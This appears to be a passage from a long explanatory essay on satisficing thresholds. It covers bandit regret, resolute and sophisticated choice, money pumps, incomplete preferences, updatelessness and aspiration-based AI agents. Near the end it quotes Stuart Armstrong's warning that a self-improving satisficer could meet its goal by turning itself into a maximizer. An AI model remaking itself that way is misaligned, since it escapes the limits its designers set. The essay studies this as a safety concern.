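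If the agent knew when the changes happened, it could restart an ordinary satisficing algorithm after each one, and its satisficing regret would be of order L. Zhang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, the best achievable regret is of order L log T whenever L is at least 2. So a single change is enough to rule out constant regret in general, even though the threshold is always realizable.

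The proof uses two options, one above the threshold and one the same distance below it, that swap places at every change. An agent that abandons its option after a few poor rewards reacts quickly to a real change, but it also raises false alarms, and a longer run gives it more chances to raise them. To keep false alarms rare, it must wait for an amount of evidence that grows with log T, and after a real change it accumulates satisficing regret while it waits.

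Old data make the delay worse. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 0.7 has chosen one option 10,000 times, with an average reward of 0.8, when the option's true average drops to 0.6. Under SAT-UCB's first rule, the option will look acceptable for about another 10,000 rounds, because the rule averages all the rewards the agent has received from it. SELECT's stricter test would take about 3,000 rounds to reject it. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm also calculates averages over only the latest 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rewards, and drops an option if any of these averages is clearly below the threshold. The agent then tries all the options in turn until one is clearly above it. The algorithm achieves regret of order L log T.

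The extra regret is small if changes are rare. With a fixed number of changes, the average loss per round still shrinks towards zero, because going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T. If the options change at a steady rate, say once every thousand rounds, L grows along with T, and so does the regret. The threshold was suitable throughout, so freezing it didn't cause this regret. An agent with a moving threshold would also have to notice that its option had become worse.

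Zhang and colleagues also identify a special case in which Simple-Sat's expected satisficing regret again stays below a constant that depends on neither T nor L. One option must stay above the threshold throughout, and no option may fall from acceptable to unacceptable, although unacceptable options may improve. An agent that has settled on an acceptable option then never has to check whether it has become unacceptable. The researchers note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and leave open exactly when constant regret is possible.

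Their analysis assumes that some option always exceeds the threshold, so it does not cover a goal that becomes temporarily impossible. Feng and colleagues' fallback handles an impossible goal, but their proof assumes that the options never change.

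## Is it rational to keep a threshold one now thinks mistaken?

The designers of a bandit algorithm can fix its threshold permanently, but a person who sets a threshold may later think it was a mistake and must then decide whether to keep following it.

Suppose an agent sets a threshold of 80 on Monday. On Wednesday it will choose between a sure 50 and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing. The agent thinks the gamble's chance of paying is equally likely to be 99% or 1%, and it will learn which on Tuesday. If the chance is 1%, the agent will decide that 80 was unrealistic, lower its threshold to 40 and want the sure 50. But on Monday it would rather gamble even in that case, since a 1% chance of reaching 80 is better than none. It can wait and choose freely on Wednesday, or pay 5 on Monday to commit itself irrevocably to the gamble.

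### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive agent adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether it will follow through. It waits, planning to gamble regardless of the news, then drops the plan if the news is bad.

A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last decision to predict its later choices, and considers only plans it would follow. It foresees that bad news will change its mind. Waiting therefore gives it a 49.5% chance of reaching 80, while committing gives it 50%, so it pays the 5 to commit.

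A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best now and follows it even when it would otherwise choose differently. It waits, then gambles on Wednesday even if the chance of winning is 1%.

| Agent | On Monday | On Wednesday, after bad news | Chance of reaching 80, as seen on Monday | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Waits | Takes the sure 50 | 49.5% | 74.5 |
| Sophisticated | Pays 5 to commit | Has no choice left | 50% | 45 |
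| Resolute | Waits | Gambles | 50% | 50 |

The resolute agent does best by Monday's threshold, because it has the same chance of reaching it as the sophisticated agent and also keeps the 5. The naive agent has by far the highest average payoff. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, report that most decision theorists think rationality requires sophistication, but the sophisticated agent has the lowest average payoff here.

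Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares the three approaches using an example from the economist Peter Hammond that has the same structure as this one. A person would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but will become an addict if he starts. The naive person starts and becomes an addict, the sophisticated person never starts, and the resolute person starts and stops in time. Resoluteness looks attractive there because the person would change his mind as a result of addiction. In the threshold example, the agent changes its mind because it receives accurate information about the gamble, and the change is worth 24.5 to it on average.

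### The case for resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that resolute choice is better than sophisticated choice, partly because traders can exploit sophisticated agents. In the example, the sophisticated agent pays 5 for protection against its own later choice, while the resolute agent gets the same protection for free.

McClennen and another philosopher, David Gauthier, also had a more general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. Any payment would arrive hours before the time to drink, so drinking would then gain you nothing. If you always do whatever serves you best at the time, you know you won't drink, so you probably can't form the intention.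 Someone who sticks to worthwhile plans can form it and collect the million.

Gauthier and McClennen conclude that being rational means following the way of deliberating that best serves your concerns, even if it sometimes calls for an action that doesn't serve them best. They accept that it is rational to drink the toxin, which many philosophers find absurd.

Whether their argument supports keeping the threshold of 80 depends on what the agent cares about. If it cares only about reaching 80, resolute choice serves it best. If it cares about money and uses the threshold as a shortcut, it deliberates best by letting Tuesday's news change its choice, so the argument favours dropping the threshold.

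The economist Mark Machina gave a different reason to follow an earlier plan. He rejected the usual assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, arguing that a risk the agent has already faced may still matter. In Lotito's account, he treated such a risk as "borne" rather than irrelevant. The woman in Wakker's example declined free information because she expected to change her mind and take the sure 30 once she knew she had survived the draw. If she counted the draw as a risk she had borne, she would still prefer a 20% chance of 40 to a 25% chance of 30, so she would stick to her plan and could accept the information safely.

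Her preferences between whole gambles never change, but the agent in the threshold example has a new threshold on Wednesday, and counting past risks does not bring the old one back. With a threshold of 80, the plan to gamble regardless had a 50% chance of success, and the plan to take the sure 50 after bad news had a 49.5% chance. With a threshold of 40, gambling regardless still had a 50% chance, but taking the 50 after bad news had a 99.5% chance. So an agent that counts the risks it has already faced but judges by its new threshold still takes the sure 50.

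### Six ways to be resolute

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it works. He finds six versions in the literature and rejects all of them as defences against money pumps. Applied to the threshold example, they look like this:

| Version | What happens after the bad news | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The agent prefers the sure 50 but gambles | It is irrational to choose against a preference that already reflects everything you care about |
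| Revision | The agent has changed its preferences and now wants to gamble | If you must give up your preferences to escape exploitation, the preferences were at fault |
| Constraint | The agent cannot take the 50 | You can still depart from a plan after adopting it, and a real constraint would be an extra option |
| Second-order | The agent prefers the 50, but a separate preference for steadfastness makes it gamble | A preference for steadfastness belongs with the agent's other preferences |
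| Fine-grained | The agent prefers gambling as planned to taking the 50 and breaking its plan | Having once adopted a plan is no reason to care about it now |
| Conservative | The agent takes the 50, because it follows a plan only until it prefers not to | This gives no protection when the agent prefers to deviate |

A defender of the counter-preferential version can reply that the agent does better by following its plan than it would have without one. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason only when the agent made the plan. The resolute agent's plan saved it 5 on Monday, but on Wednesday it can take a sure 50, which it prefers to gambling.

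Gustafsson's reply to the fine-grained version also applies to Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than choose a child, and once the coin has landed she wants to abide by it. Gustafsson says she does so because she cares about fairness, so a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from the child getting it unfairly. On this account, she does not need to care about past risks for their own sake.

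His weakest objection may be that adopting a binding plan is an extra option. Rabinowicz considers a similar objection in *Money Pump with Foresight* and rejects it because "a resolute agent is not a robot". The agent still has to decide at each step whether to go on, so resolving to follow a plan is different from paying 5 to remove the choice. But if the agent can still choose on Wednesday, it is still unclear why the agent should gamble.

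### A pump that survives foresight

Even an agent with cyclical preferences can escape the standard money pump by looking ahead. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and starts with A. A trader offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, at a fee of 1 each time. The fees are too small to reverse any of these preferences. The agent would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave it with A and three fees paid. It prefers C to A, so it refuses the second swap and keeps C, having paid one fee.

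Rabinowicz found that the agent loses this defence if the trader is persistent. This trader always makes three offers, repeating any refused offer at the next stage. The agent accepts the third offer because it prefers the new item and no more offers will follow. At the second stage it knows that it will make one more swap, so if it accepts, it will end one step further round the cycle, with something it prefers. At the first stage, if it accepts, it will make three swaps and end with A less 3, and if it refuses, it will make two and end with B less 2. It prefers A less 3, so it accepts every offer.

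Repeating the offer does not help the trader complete a cycle of the threshold pump, because an agent that refuses the gamble when its threshold is 80 will refuse it again when its threshold has fallen to 40. The trader does better to charge the agent in advance for leaving it alone.

Rabinowicz denies that being exploitable shows that a person is irrational, even when foresight cannot prevent the exploitation. Suppose a man has good reason to expect that someone will brainwash him into doubting a true hypothesis. He thinks there is a one in five chance that he will come to give the hypothesis a probability of 50%, and that if he does, it will really be 75% likely. A bookmaker sells him two bets, both fair by his present beliefs. One costs 1 and pays 5 if he comes to give the hypothesis 50%. The other costs 15 and pays 20 if the hypothesis is true, with a full refund if he never comes to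 give it 50%.

If the brainwashing fails, he loses 1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. If it works, he wins 4 on the first bet but loses 5 on the second, because he sells it back for 10, which now seems to him a fair price. He is down 1 either way. Foreseeing this does not help him if the bookmaker adds a small reward for each bet and will make the last offer regardless, because his later self would accept that offer even if he had refused the earlier bets. He is still right to distrust his future beliefs.

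Rabinowicz concedes that the comparison may not hold for an agent with cyclical preferences, which expects to be no worse at judging later than now. The comparison better fits the agent with a moving threshold, because on Monday that agent expects to adopt a standard it considers too low.

Rabinowicz holds that rationality in action is local, so whether a decision is rational depends on what the agent believes and values when making it. He compares a person over time to a married couple with shared money. Suppose the wife ranks y above x and x above z, while the husband ranks z above y. A trader can swap her x for y, his y for z, and then her z for x, taking a fee each time. Neither spouse makes an irrational choice. It would be good for the couple to coordinate and for a person to have self-control, but Rabinowicz thinks rationality requires neither.

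He suggests a compromise called wise choice, in which an agent considers only plans it expects to follow if it adopts them. In the threshold example, an agent waits if it knows that it sticks to its plans, and pays the 5 if it knows that it does not.

### Selves that share one purse

Hedden (2012) argues in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* that requirements of rationality apply to a person at a moment, not over time. On his view, your only options at any moment are the decisions you can make then. A sequence of choices is never one of your options, so it can't be irrational, even if each choice in it contributes to a loss you saw coming.

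One of Hedden's cases comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young left-wing Russian nobleman will inherit $100,000 at 60, when he will be right-wing. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to donate regardless of what the other does, but the donations cancel out, and both selves would rather that neither had donated. Hedden compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for them individually and both end up worse off. Few people would call the pair irrational, and he thinks the two selves of one person are not irrational either. If the nobleman could bind his later self, he would, and the problem would disappear.

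On this view, the agents with thresholds of 80 and 40 in the threshold pump are like two people who share a purse. Neither is irrational to pay the trader, even though the purse loses 2. Gustafsson disagrees with Hedden and Rabinowicz about what the loss means, because he thinks that pumps do reveal irrational preferences. But none of the three thinks rationality requires the agent to gamble on Wednesday once it prefers the sure 50. To keep its threshold of 80, the agent needs either a real constraint, like the one that costs 5, or a reason not to reconsider the threshold.

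### When to reopen a plan

The philosopher Michael Bratman offers a reason not to reconsider. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people need plans to achieve anything complicated and must take them seriously to benefit from them. This creates a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. This pressure would help the indifferent agent that lets a trader reduce its guaranteed 50 to its threshold of 40. If it had planned to keep the 50, indifference would not be enough to make it change course. Gustafsson doubts that an agent with no preference either way would be irrational to depart from its plan.

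Bratman adds that people should consider how they will see things when the plan is complete, and should usually avoid changes they will regret. By this test, the saver should keep her plan because she will regret spending her retirement contributions, while the agent with a 1% chance of winning should drop its plan because it will probably regret gambling. The test also counts against the swaps in the threshold pump, since an agent that returns to its sure payment with 48 will wish it had never traded.

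Whether the agent regrets paying for the gamble depends on when it looks back. It is glad to have paid while it holds the gamble and its threshold is 80, and regrets it only once the threshold falls. To be guided by regret, the agent must therefore know which of its later standards to trust, which is what it was trying to find out. Bratman allows that regret can be misguided, and in some of his later work he suggests that people may be under rational pressure to change their preferences instead of acting against them.

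Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether people need such plans. Someone taking a break from writing a memo can surf the web for one more second without missing the deadline, but cannot keep doing so indefinitely. They argue that it is enough to stop in good time, whether or not the writer chose a moment in advance. If they are right, a frozen threshold is one way to avoid going too far, but an agent that can stop at an acceptable point without one does not need it.

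*Reconsidering Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) sets out and criticizes Richard Holton's account of resolutions. Holton thinks temptation often works by changing people's judgement. When a smoker who has resolved to quit lights a cigarette, he has usually persuaded himself that this one is fine, so he can't rely on his judgement to resist. Holton therefore takes a resolution to be a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. The smoker resists by refusing to reconsider.

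Liberman argues that an added intention not to reconsider gives way as easily as the original intention. Suppose a homeowner has resolved to refuse any offer below $15,000, but after weeks of viewings an offer of $13,000 starts to look attractive. She seems to have a reason to accept it, and so a reason to intend to accept it. She can't sensibly intend both to accept and to refuse, so she seems to have a reason to reconsider refusing. She also intends not to reconsider, and doing so would be weak-willed unless she gave up that intention first. So she seems to have an equally strong reason to reconsider that intention too. Liberman proposes that a resolution pairs an intention with a higher-order desire, and thinks this desire can block a temptation that an intention cannot.

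Even if Holton's method works, it has a drawback for anyone with a threshold. An owner who refuses to reconsider her $15,000 threshold is safe from her own impatience, but she will also ignore the closure of the town's main employer. Her impatience and the closure may both seem to her like reasons to accept less.

Hedden, in a later passage that Liberman quotes, says that whether to reconsider an intention depends on your record. If you usually form sensible intentions and usually want to reconsider them because of temptation, you should not reconsider unless you have strong evidence that this time is different. How strong the evidence must be depends on the cost of each mistake. In the threshold example, an agent that keeps gambling when the chance of winning is 1% gives up 49 on average. If acting on misleading news costs a fee of 1, an agent that wants the highest average payoff should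 act on the news when it is more than 2% likely to be genuine. If acting on misleading news costs 10, the figure rises to about 17%.

### A change of desire or new evidence?

These theories suggest that one should keep a plan when only one's desires have changed, and reconsider it after learning something unforeseen. Similarly, the usual definition of diachronic consistency, as Lotito explains it, rules out only changes of plan that are not due to new information. The rule works for the saver, who learns nothing new before she spends her pension money. It does not stop the threshold pump, because the agent there raises its threshold on hearing that a colleague made 80 in an unrelated venture, and that information is both true and new.

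To exclude the colleague's success, the agent needs to ask whether the news changes what its options can deliver or what it needs.

| What happens | Is it new evidence? | Does it bear on the options or the need? | Should the agent reconsider its threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saver fancies a treat | No | No | No |
| A colleague makes 80 in an unrelated venture | Yes | No | No |
| The gamble turns out to pay 1% of the time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
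| A traveller who needs 40 for the train learns that it is cancelled and a taxi costs 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A buyer claims that no house in town now sells for more than $9,000 | Perhaps | Only if it is true | Only after checking |

With this question added, the rule distinguishes the money pump's news from real news about what is achievable. The agent must also ask about its needs, as the traveller's case shows. The cancelled train changes neither the payoffs nor the odds, but it gives her an excellent reason to raise her threshold.

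The rule does not help against lies. A buyer who wants a cheap house can invent bad news about the market, and the owner cannot tell from its content alone that it is false. She has to check the sales records or at least notice that the buyer would profit if she believed him. If Holton is right that temptation changes judgement, people can also mislead themselves. A tired seller, for example, may sincerely conclude that the market has turned.

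Foreseen evidence causes a different difficulty. The agent in the threshold example knew on Monday that the gamble might turn out to pay only 1% of the time, and planned to gamble anyway. A rule that reopens plans only for unforeseen evidence would require it to gamble, but would let it take the 50 if it had never considered that possibility. Yet Wednesday's odds and payoffs are the same in both cases, so whether the agent foresaw the bad news does not affect how much it would lose by gambling. Its reason for choosing 80 matters more. It should gamble in both cases if it needs 80, and take the 50 in both if 80 was a guess at what it could get.

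An agent that reconsiders its threshold only in response to true and relevant news can still lose money if it foresees that news. Tuesday's news is true and relevant, yet the sophisticated agent pays 5 on Monday to stop itself from acting on it. To use the news without paying, the agent would have to accept the lower threshold in advance, while it still thinks that 80 is right.

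## Can an agent commit to a rule for revising the threshold instead of a number?

An agent can commit in advance to a rule for when to lower its threshold. Such a rule is a contingent threshold, which sets a level for each result the agent might see.

In the example of the free signal, the rule could be to aim for 80 if the gamble's chance of paying turns out to be 0.9 and for 40 if it turns out to be 0.1. The agent then averages 70, while an agent with its threshold frozen at either number averages 50.

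### How to judge the rule

An agent that judged this rule by its current threshold, whether 40 or 80, would reject it, just as it would pay to avoid the signal. The rule is attractive only if judged by its average payoff, so whoever writes it must use the underlying utility at least once.

The agent can't avoid this by choosing the rule that makes it succeed most often. Under the rule above, it meets the applicable threshold 95% of the time, but it would never fail if the threshold were always 40, or always zero. An agent that cared only about meeting the applicable threshold would even prefer a broken signal that always showed 0.1, since bad news makes its task easier.

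### Rules that reopen the pump

Fixing a rule in advance does not by itself prevent a money pump. The agent that changed its threshold when it heard news of its colleagues would have lost just as much if it had written down its responses beforehand.

| Rule for the threshold | What a trader needs to run the pump |
|---|---|
| 80 after one colleague's success, 40 after another's contentment | A supply of gossip |
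| 80 while holding the sure payment, 40 while holding the gamble | Only a standing offer to swap |
| 80 or 40 according to the latest report on the gamble | Two conflicting reports, repeated in turn |
| 80 if all the reports together put the gamble's chance above one half, otherwise 40 | New reports that change the estimate |

The last rule resists money pumps because the threshold depends on all the evidence about the payoffs and nothing else. Hearing an old report again or making a swap doesn't change the threshold. It stays fixed until a new report arrives, so no trader can lead the agent through a cycle of swaps that loses money.

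### Why honest news is hard to steer

New reports could still push the threshold up and down, but a trader who knows no more than the agent can't predict which way the next one will push it. For an agent that revises its probabilities by conditionalization, the estimate today always equals the average of the estimates it might hold tomorrow:

**Estimate today = Σₑ P(e) × estimate after seeing e**

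In the signal example, 0.5 is the average of 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent expected its estimate to be higher tomorrow, it would already have a reason to raise it.

An agent that broke this rule would be easy to exploit. Suppose its estimate of the gamble's chance is 0.5 today and will certainly be 0.6 tomorrow. A trader can pay the agent 0.50 today for a ticket that pays 1 if the gamble wins, then sell the ticket back tomorrow for 0.60. The agent thinks both prices are fair, but it loses 0.10 whether or not the gamble wins. *There are no coherence theorems*, a forum post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, states the general result: an agent can be led into bets that guarantee a loss if and only if it updates by some rule other than conditionalization.

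However, a trader may not need to predict the news. If the estimate hovers around one half, small, honest reports will keep moving the threshold between 40 and 80. A rise from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 2 to the gamble's average payoff, but an agent that now aims for 80 would pay up to 20 for the gamble. The trader can leave his offer open and collect a fee each time the estimate crosses one half.

The agent can reduce these losses by using two cutoffs, raising the threshold to 80 only when the estimate reaches 0.6 and lowering it to 40 only when the estimate falls to 0.4. However much honest news arrives, the estimate will rise from the lower cutoff to the upper one at most twice on average. Someone who bought the ticket whenever the estimate fell to 0.4, and sold it once the estimate rose to 0.6, would make at least 0.2 on every completed rise. He would lose at most 0.4, on a last ticket that never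 recovered. Nobody can make a profit on average by trading at fair prices, so the average number of completed rises cannot exceed two.

Because of the gap, the agent may hold a gamble worth 40 on average instead of the sure 50, or the sure 50 instead of a gamble worth nearly 60. The threshold also now depends on the order of the evidence as well as the total. At an estimate of 0.5, it is 80 if the estimate last entered the gap from above and 40 if it last entered from below.

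### Bad luck or a pump?

The argument about prediction fails when the trader knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose he has eight reports on the gamble, each right three times in four. Four put the chance of winning at 0.9 and four at 0.1. He shows them to an agent with a single cutoff at 0.5, alternating between the two kinds and starting with a 0.9 report.

The first report raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, so the agent pays 1 for the gamble. The second returns the estimate to 0.5, so the agent's threshold drops to 40 and it pays 1 to return to the sure 42. After eight reports, it has paid 8 and holds the sure 42 again, and its evidence is as balanced as it was at the start. If it had seen all eight reports together, it would have paid nothing. With the two cutoffs, it would have paid 1 for the gamble and kept it.

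A public source could happen to publish the same reports in the same order, and the agent would lose the same 8. The payments would be the same in both cases, but the cases differ in what someone with the agent's information could have foreseen. Honest reports would come out in this order about once in 800 times, so the pattern should make the agent suspect that somebody is choosing the order.

Gustafsson mentions a different test, proposed by the philosopher Rachael Briggs, which asks whether the exploiter behaves as the agent expects. By this test, an agent that believed the reports came in random order was deceived, so its loss doesn't show that it was irrational. An agent that knew the trader had arranged the reports to alternate and still paid eight times has no such excuse. It could have waited for the last report, because the draw happens only after trading stops.

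### A threshold that can only fall

A simpler way to prevent cycles is to let the threshold move in only one direction. If the agent in the threshold pump starts at 40 and its threshold can only fall, it never buys the gamble. If it starts at 80, it pays 1 for the gamble, then 1 to return to the sure payment when its threshold falls to 40. No later news can make it buy the gamble again, so it pays at most 2 in fees. With more threshold levels it could make more round trips, but each one uses up at least one drop in the threshold.

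This agent needs no probabilities and no theory of which news is relevant. But anyone who makes it pessimistic, even briefly, can lower its threshold permanently. A buyer who shows the homeowner the three worst sales of the year may bring her threshold down from $15,000 to $12,000, and she cannot raise it again when she reads about ten good sales the next day.

Honest news can do the same damage. Suppose a seller thinks the market is equally likely to be strong or weak, and news arrives in small pieces until the truth is clear. She permanently lowers her threshold if her estimated chance of a strong market ever falls to 40%. Her estimate will either fall to 40% or reach 100% first, and its expected value must be 50%, so she has a five in six chance of lowering the threshold. The market is strong in 40% of those cases, so she gets stuck with the lower threshold in two out of three strong markets.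 If she waited until her estimate fell to 10%, this would happen in one out of nine.

A threshold can also fall through many steps that are each too small to matter, much as Quinn's man with the electric device moves up one setting at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Nozick's remedy of letting an action stand for more than its direct effects. The man treats moving up one setting as if it were moving up all the remaining ones, and stops. A seller could likewise treat a $100 cut as if it were the whole decline. She could also set a floor, such as $9,000, below which the threshold never goes. The floor is itself a frozen threshold, so it could also be higher than any offer she gets.

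A threshold that can only rise has the opposite weakness. Exaggerated stories of other people's success can push it so high that the agent refuses every available option or gambles on long odds.

### Refusing to do worse than an option already turned down

The agent could instead leave its threshold unsettled and remember the options it has passed up. Thornley proposes this in reply to the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that an agent must maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation.

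Thornley's proposal concerns agents with preferential gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them, so a small improvement to one option may not create a preference. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone with a preferential gap may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg, whereas someone who was indifferent would now choose the egg and the dollar.

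An agent that can't decide whether its threshold should be 40 or 80 may have a gap of this kind. Suppose it prefers one option to another only when it would do so under both thresholds, breaking ties in favour of more money. It then has a gap between the sure 50 and the even-odds gamble, because it would prefer the sure 50 under a threshold of 40 and the gamble under a threshold of 80. If it accepts any choice that one of the thresholds supports, it may pay 1 for the gamble and 1 to go back, as the agent in the threshold pump did. It would then have 48, although it prefers a sure 50 to a sure 48 under both thresholds. Gustafsson discusses an example from Rabinowicz with the same two rankings.

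Under Thornley's rule, an agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it turned down earlier. The agent turned down a sure 50 when it took the gamble, so it now refuses a sure 48. It pays one fee and keeps the gamble.

According to Thornley, the rule never makes the agent act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work backwards from the last one. To prove this, he supposes the opposite, that the rule forces the agent to take an option C when it prefers B, because B is worse than an option A that it passed up. Since C is worse than B and B is worse than A, C must be worse than A. But then every option still ahead when the agent passed up A was worse than A, and an agent that worked backwards would have taken A.

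The proof assumes the agent's preferences don't change, so it covers an undecided agent but not one whose threshold moves. Once the threshold falls from 80 to 40, the agent strictly prefers the sure 48 to the gamble, but the rule still requires it to gamble.

Gustafsson rejects the idea behind the rule. Once the agent holds the gamble, the sure 50 is gone, and he regards it as a sunk cost that should have no influence on the choice between the gamble and 48. He thinks the mistake was buying the gamble, since the agent could see that it might later pay to return. Without the rule, though, even a cautious agent with preferential gaps can lose money for certain. His demonstration, with the sure 50 and the gamble filled in, runs as follows:

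| Stage | If the agent accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure 49, and trading ends | Goes to stage 2 |
| 2 | Sure 48, and trading ends | Goes to stage 3 |
| 3 | The gamble, and trading ends | Goes to stage 4 |
| 4 | The gamble less 1 | Sure 50 |

At stage 4, the agent has a gap between its two options and might end up with the gamble minus 1. To avoid that, it takes the gamble at stage 3. At stage 2 it is therefore choosing between 48 and the gamble, and might take the 48. To avoid that, it accepts 49 at stage 1, although it could have had 50 by refusing every offer.

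Thornley's rule blocks this pump. An agent that reaches stage 4 has already turned down the gamble, so it rejects the gamble less 1 and takes the 50. Knowing this, it can safely refuse all three earlier offers. The disagreement is therefore about whether a past refusal may guide a present choice. Gustafsson's pump does not settle this, because the argument for paying at stage 1 assumes that a past refusal may not.

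Sami Petersen develops the proposal in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. From the plans it now finds acceptable, the agent picks any plan that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that an agent following the rule avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, whether it plans naively or works backwards, including when it is uncertain what will happen.

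Comparing whole plans matters when an agent gets new information. Suppose the agent takes the gamble and then learns that the chance of winning is only 1 in 10. Read literally, Thornley's rule still forbids the agent from accepting a sure 48, because it once turned down 50. Under Petersen's rule, "take the gamble, but go back if the news is bad" can be an acceptable plan from the start.

One objection is that such an agent ends up behaving as if it had never been undecided. Petersen replies that what matters is which plans were acceptable at the start. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards either. An observer can then predict where it will stop, but that does not show the mule preferred that option all along. John Wentworth, who had argued against agents of this kind in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, answered that the mule is free only until its first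 step, and that afterwards the agent acts as if its preferences were complete.

Wentworth's point is hard to avoid for an agent with two candidate thresholds. Once the agent has bought the gamble, it refuses to trade back, as an agent with its threshold frozen at 80 would. The rule protects the agent as a frozen threshold would, without requiring it to choose a number, but its first choice, which may have been arbitrary, then largely determines which threshold it acts on.

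### When the rule follows all the evidence

Another problem is that a contingent threshold that responds well to evidence can turn the agent into a maximizer. With a single cutoff at one half, the agent chooses the gamble exactly when the gamble's average payoff exceeds 50, as an agent that maximizes average payoff would. Extending the rule to every set of options and odds leads to something like Abbas and Matheson's aspiration equivalent, and the agent then has to do all the calculation that maximizing involves.

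This matters to someone who wanted the agent to have limited ambitions, but not to someone who used the threshold only as a shortcut and can do the calculation. A homeowner may tell a broker to accept $15,000 because she wants a quick sale and no haggling. If the broker's threshold follows the market, news that similar houses are selling for $40,000 will make him hold out for $40,000, perhaps for months.

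She can keep the rule and add a cap. The threshold could fall when the market is weak and rise when it is strong, but never go above $20,000. The cap has to be frozen, since a cap that rose with the evidence would impose no limit.

Above its cap, a capped threshold has the same drawbacks as a frozen one. Suppose an agent whose threshold is capped at 80 can choose between a 0.9 chance of 100 and a 0.8 chance of 200. It takes the first because that is more likely to reach 80, even though the first averages 90 and the second 160. News about the larger prize has no value to the agent unless it changes the chance of reaching 80. As with any frozen threshold, this is a loss only if the agent's owner has some use for more than 80.

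### The prior behind the rule

Whoever writes the rule must decide in advance how much to trust each kind of news. That decision depends on a prior, the probabilities held before the news arrives, so a bad prior leads to a bad rule. If the agent trusts a signal that a trader can fake, the trader can alternate between showing 0.9 and 0.1 and run the original money pump.

The same difficulty arises in a debate about updatelessness. An updateless agent uses its prior to choose a policy that specifies what to do after every observation, and follows it even when its observations make another action look better. Petersen treats the idea as an informal version of resolute choice. A contingent threshold works the same way, except that it specifies an aspiration level for each observation instead of an action.

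The discussion followed an essay by Martín Soto, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, because learning is just responding to news in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can let its actions depend on what it learns, but thought the difficulty was deciding when it should. An agent that responds to information can adapt to its situation but may be exploited by others, and no rule independent of the agent's beliefs determines whether the benefit outweighs the risk.

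The house sale shows how much depends on those beliefs. Suppose the seller would rather keep the house than take less than $12,000, and every buyer says he will not pay more than $13,000. Some buyers mean it, but the others would pay $15,000 if she held firm. If she commits to lowering her threshold to $13,000 whenever she hears this, she always gains $1,000. If she freezes it at $15,000, she gains $3,000 from the buyers who are bluffing and nothing from the rest.

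| Share of buyers who mean it, by her prior | Average gain if the threshold responds | Average gain if it is frozen at $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One half | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Two thirds | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Three quarters | $1,000 | $750 |

Two sellers with different priors will write opposite rules, and what the buyers say cannot show which seller is right because they all say the same thing. The buyer may have a prior too. If the buyer commits to $13,000 because he expects most sellers to give way, and the seller commits to $15,000 because she expects most buyers to be bluffing, the sale falls through even if both would have preferred $14,000 to no sale.

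One participant in the discussion suggested that an agent should update on its own calculations but not on what it observes. Soto replied that this line may not be sharp, and that other agents may still gain by crossing it. He also argued that the same conflict arises when the agent decides which information to respond to. If it uses everything it knows to decide, it loses the benefit of commitment, and if it doesn't, its choice rests on the prior again. For example, the seller could hire an agent to judge whether buyers are bluffing, but she would have to decide beforehand how far to trust his judgement, and buyers would have a reason to fool him as well.

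A richer prior would help, since it could include the possibility that the rule's author has overlooked something. But a contributor to the thread *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* argued that people have to stop specifying a prior at some point, and that they reach that point long before they know enough to commit to something forever.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, try to soften the commitment. When their agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its prior and uses the revised prior to reassess its earlier commitment. A reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply in the paper's discussion was that the agent loses nothing in the relevant sense, because it does what it would have chosen at the outset had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. Soto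 thought this approach leaves the trade-off in place and looks for partial commitments that seem sound by the agent's current prior.

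## Can an agent adjust its aspiration at every step and still keep its original promise?

Every contingent threshold so far needed somebody to choose its levels beforehand. SatisfIA, a research project led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies AI agents that do not maximize anything. It has designed an agent that calculates the levels as it goes. Whoever sets the task names a value, such as 2.5 apples, and the agent must make its expected total equal that value. The value stays fixed, but the agent's working aspiration changes after every step.

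The earlier agents sought single outcomes at or above a threshold, whereas this agent aims for an exact average. The quantity need not be one where more is better. It could be a client's weight or the global mean temperature. There is also a safety reason for not asking for "at least". *Aspiration-based Q-learning*, a report on an internship that Heitzig supervised, quotes Stuart Armstrong's warning that a satisficer able to improve itself could meet its goal by turning itself into a maximizer.

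### How the aspiration moves

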